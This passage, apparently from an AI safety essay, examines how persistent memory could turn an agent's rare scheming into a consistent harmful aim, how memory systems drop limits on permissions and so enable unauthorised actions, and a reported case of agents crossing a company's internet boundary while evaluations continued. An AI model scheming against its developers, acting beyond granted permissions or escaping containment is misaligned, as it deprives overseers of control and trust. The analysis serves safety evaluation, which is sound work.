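Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* extends the argument to a specific threat. An AI might at first scheme, or secretly work against its developers, only rarely, but its long-term memories could then make it a consistent schemer.

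Suppose an agent has a 1% chance in each session of adopting a harmful aim and recording it in its notes. Without lasting memory, about three sessions in 300 go wrong, and each harmful aim disappears when its session ends. With lasting memory, there is a 95% chance of at least one such note by the 300th session, and every later session that reads and accepts the note starts with the same aim. In the terms used by Hägele and colleagues, memory has turned variance into bias, so averaging over many sessions no longer removes the error.

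The agent might reject the note, and models that resist pressure may also resist their own bad notes, but the models that continued GPT-4o mini's drift had resisted direct pressure very well. Memory systems can also give a note more authority than it deserves. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in 48 of the 49 combinations of memory system and model tested, stored memories kept a claim but lost the limits on its use. For example, "you may change dates in the billing records, but not amounts" could become "you may change the billing records". Labelling each stored memory with its authority stopped the resulting unauthorised actions.

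Lasting memory could also help by making an agent's aims more stable, since it would preserve the engineer's rules from one job to the next. People can read notes in a file, which they can't do with a model's weights. Redwood Research thinks some of the plausible countermeasures would take fairly few resources. Whether memory improves or worsens an agent's alignment will depend partly on who may write to it and whether anyone checks it.

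### What a safety argument must now show

A developer could still argue that an agent is safe because it cannot do serious harm, but evidence that it loses track of long tasks is no longer enough to show this. The developer would have to test the model in the best available harness, with files, lasting memory and other agents to work with. A test of the model alone could badly underestimate what the system can do, since changing only the harness tripled one model's success rate on WeaveBench.

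The developer would also have to measure low success rates. An agent that completes a task one time in a hundred is useless to an employer, but if a hundred copies independently attempted a harmful plan with the same success rate, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63%. Copies of a model often fail at the same point, so the real chance could be much lower. It could also be higher if the copies share what they learn, as OpenAI's agents did.

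Clumsy agents might give themselves away before they succeed, but this helps only if people respond. In a letter to OpenAI, US congressman Greg Casar writes that OpenAI's agents first crossed the company's internet boundary on May 26, 2026. The letter says security systems flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5, and evaluations were allowed to continue each time. An argument that relies on detection has to include evidence about how quickly staff will stop an agent.

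Any argument that poor coherence limits dangerous agents would need frequent updating. Suppose a harmful plan would take a skilled person a month, or about 170 working hours. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the best agents' horizon would grow from 27 hours to 170 in under ten months. However, real plans may be harder than METR's tasks.

Finally, the developer would need separate evidence that the agent keeps its constraints, because an agent that can't carry out a month-long plan could still break them in its first few hours. Running the test with the date script and the billing tables after many compactions would provide some of that evidence.
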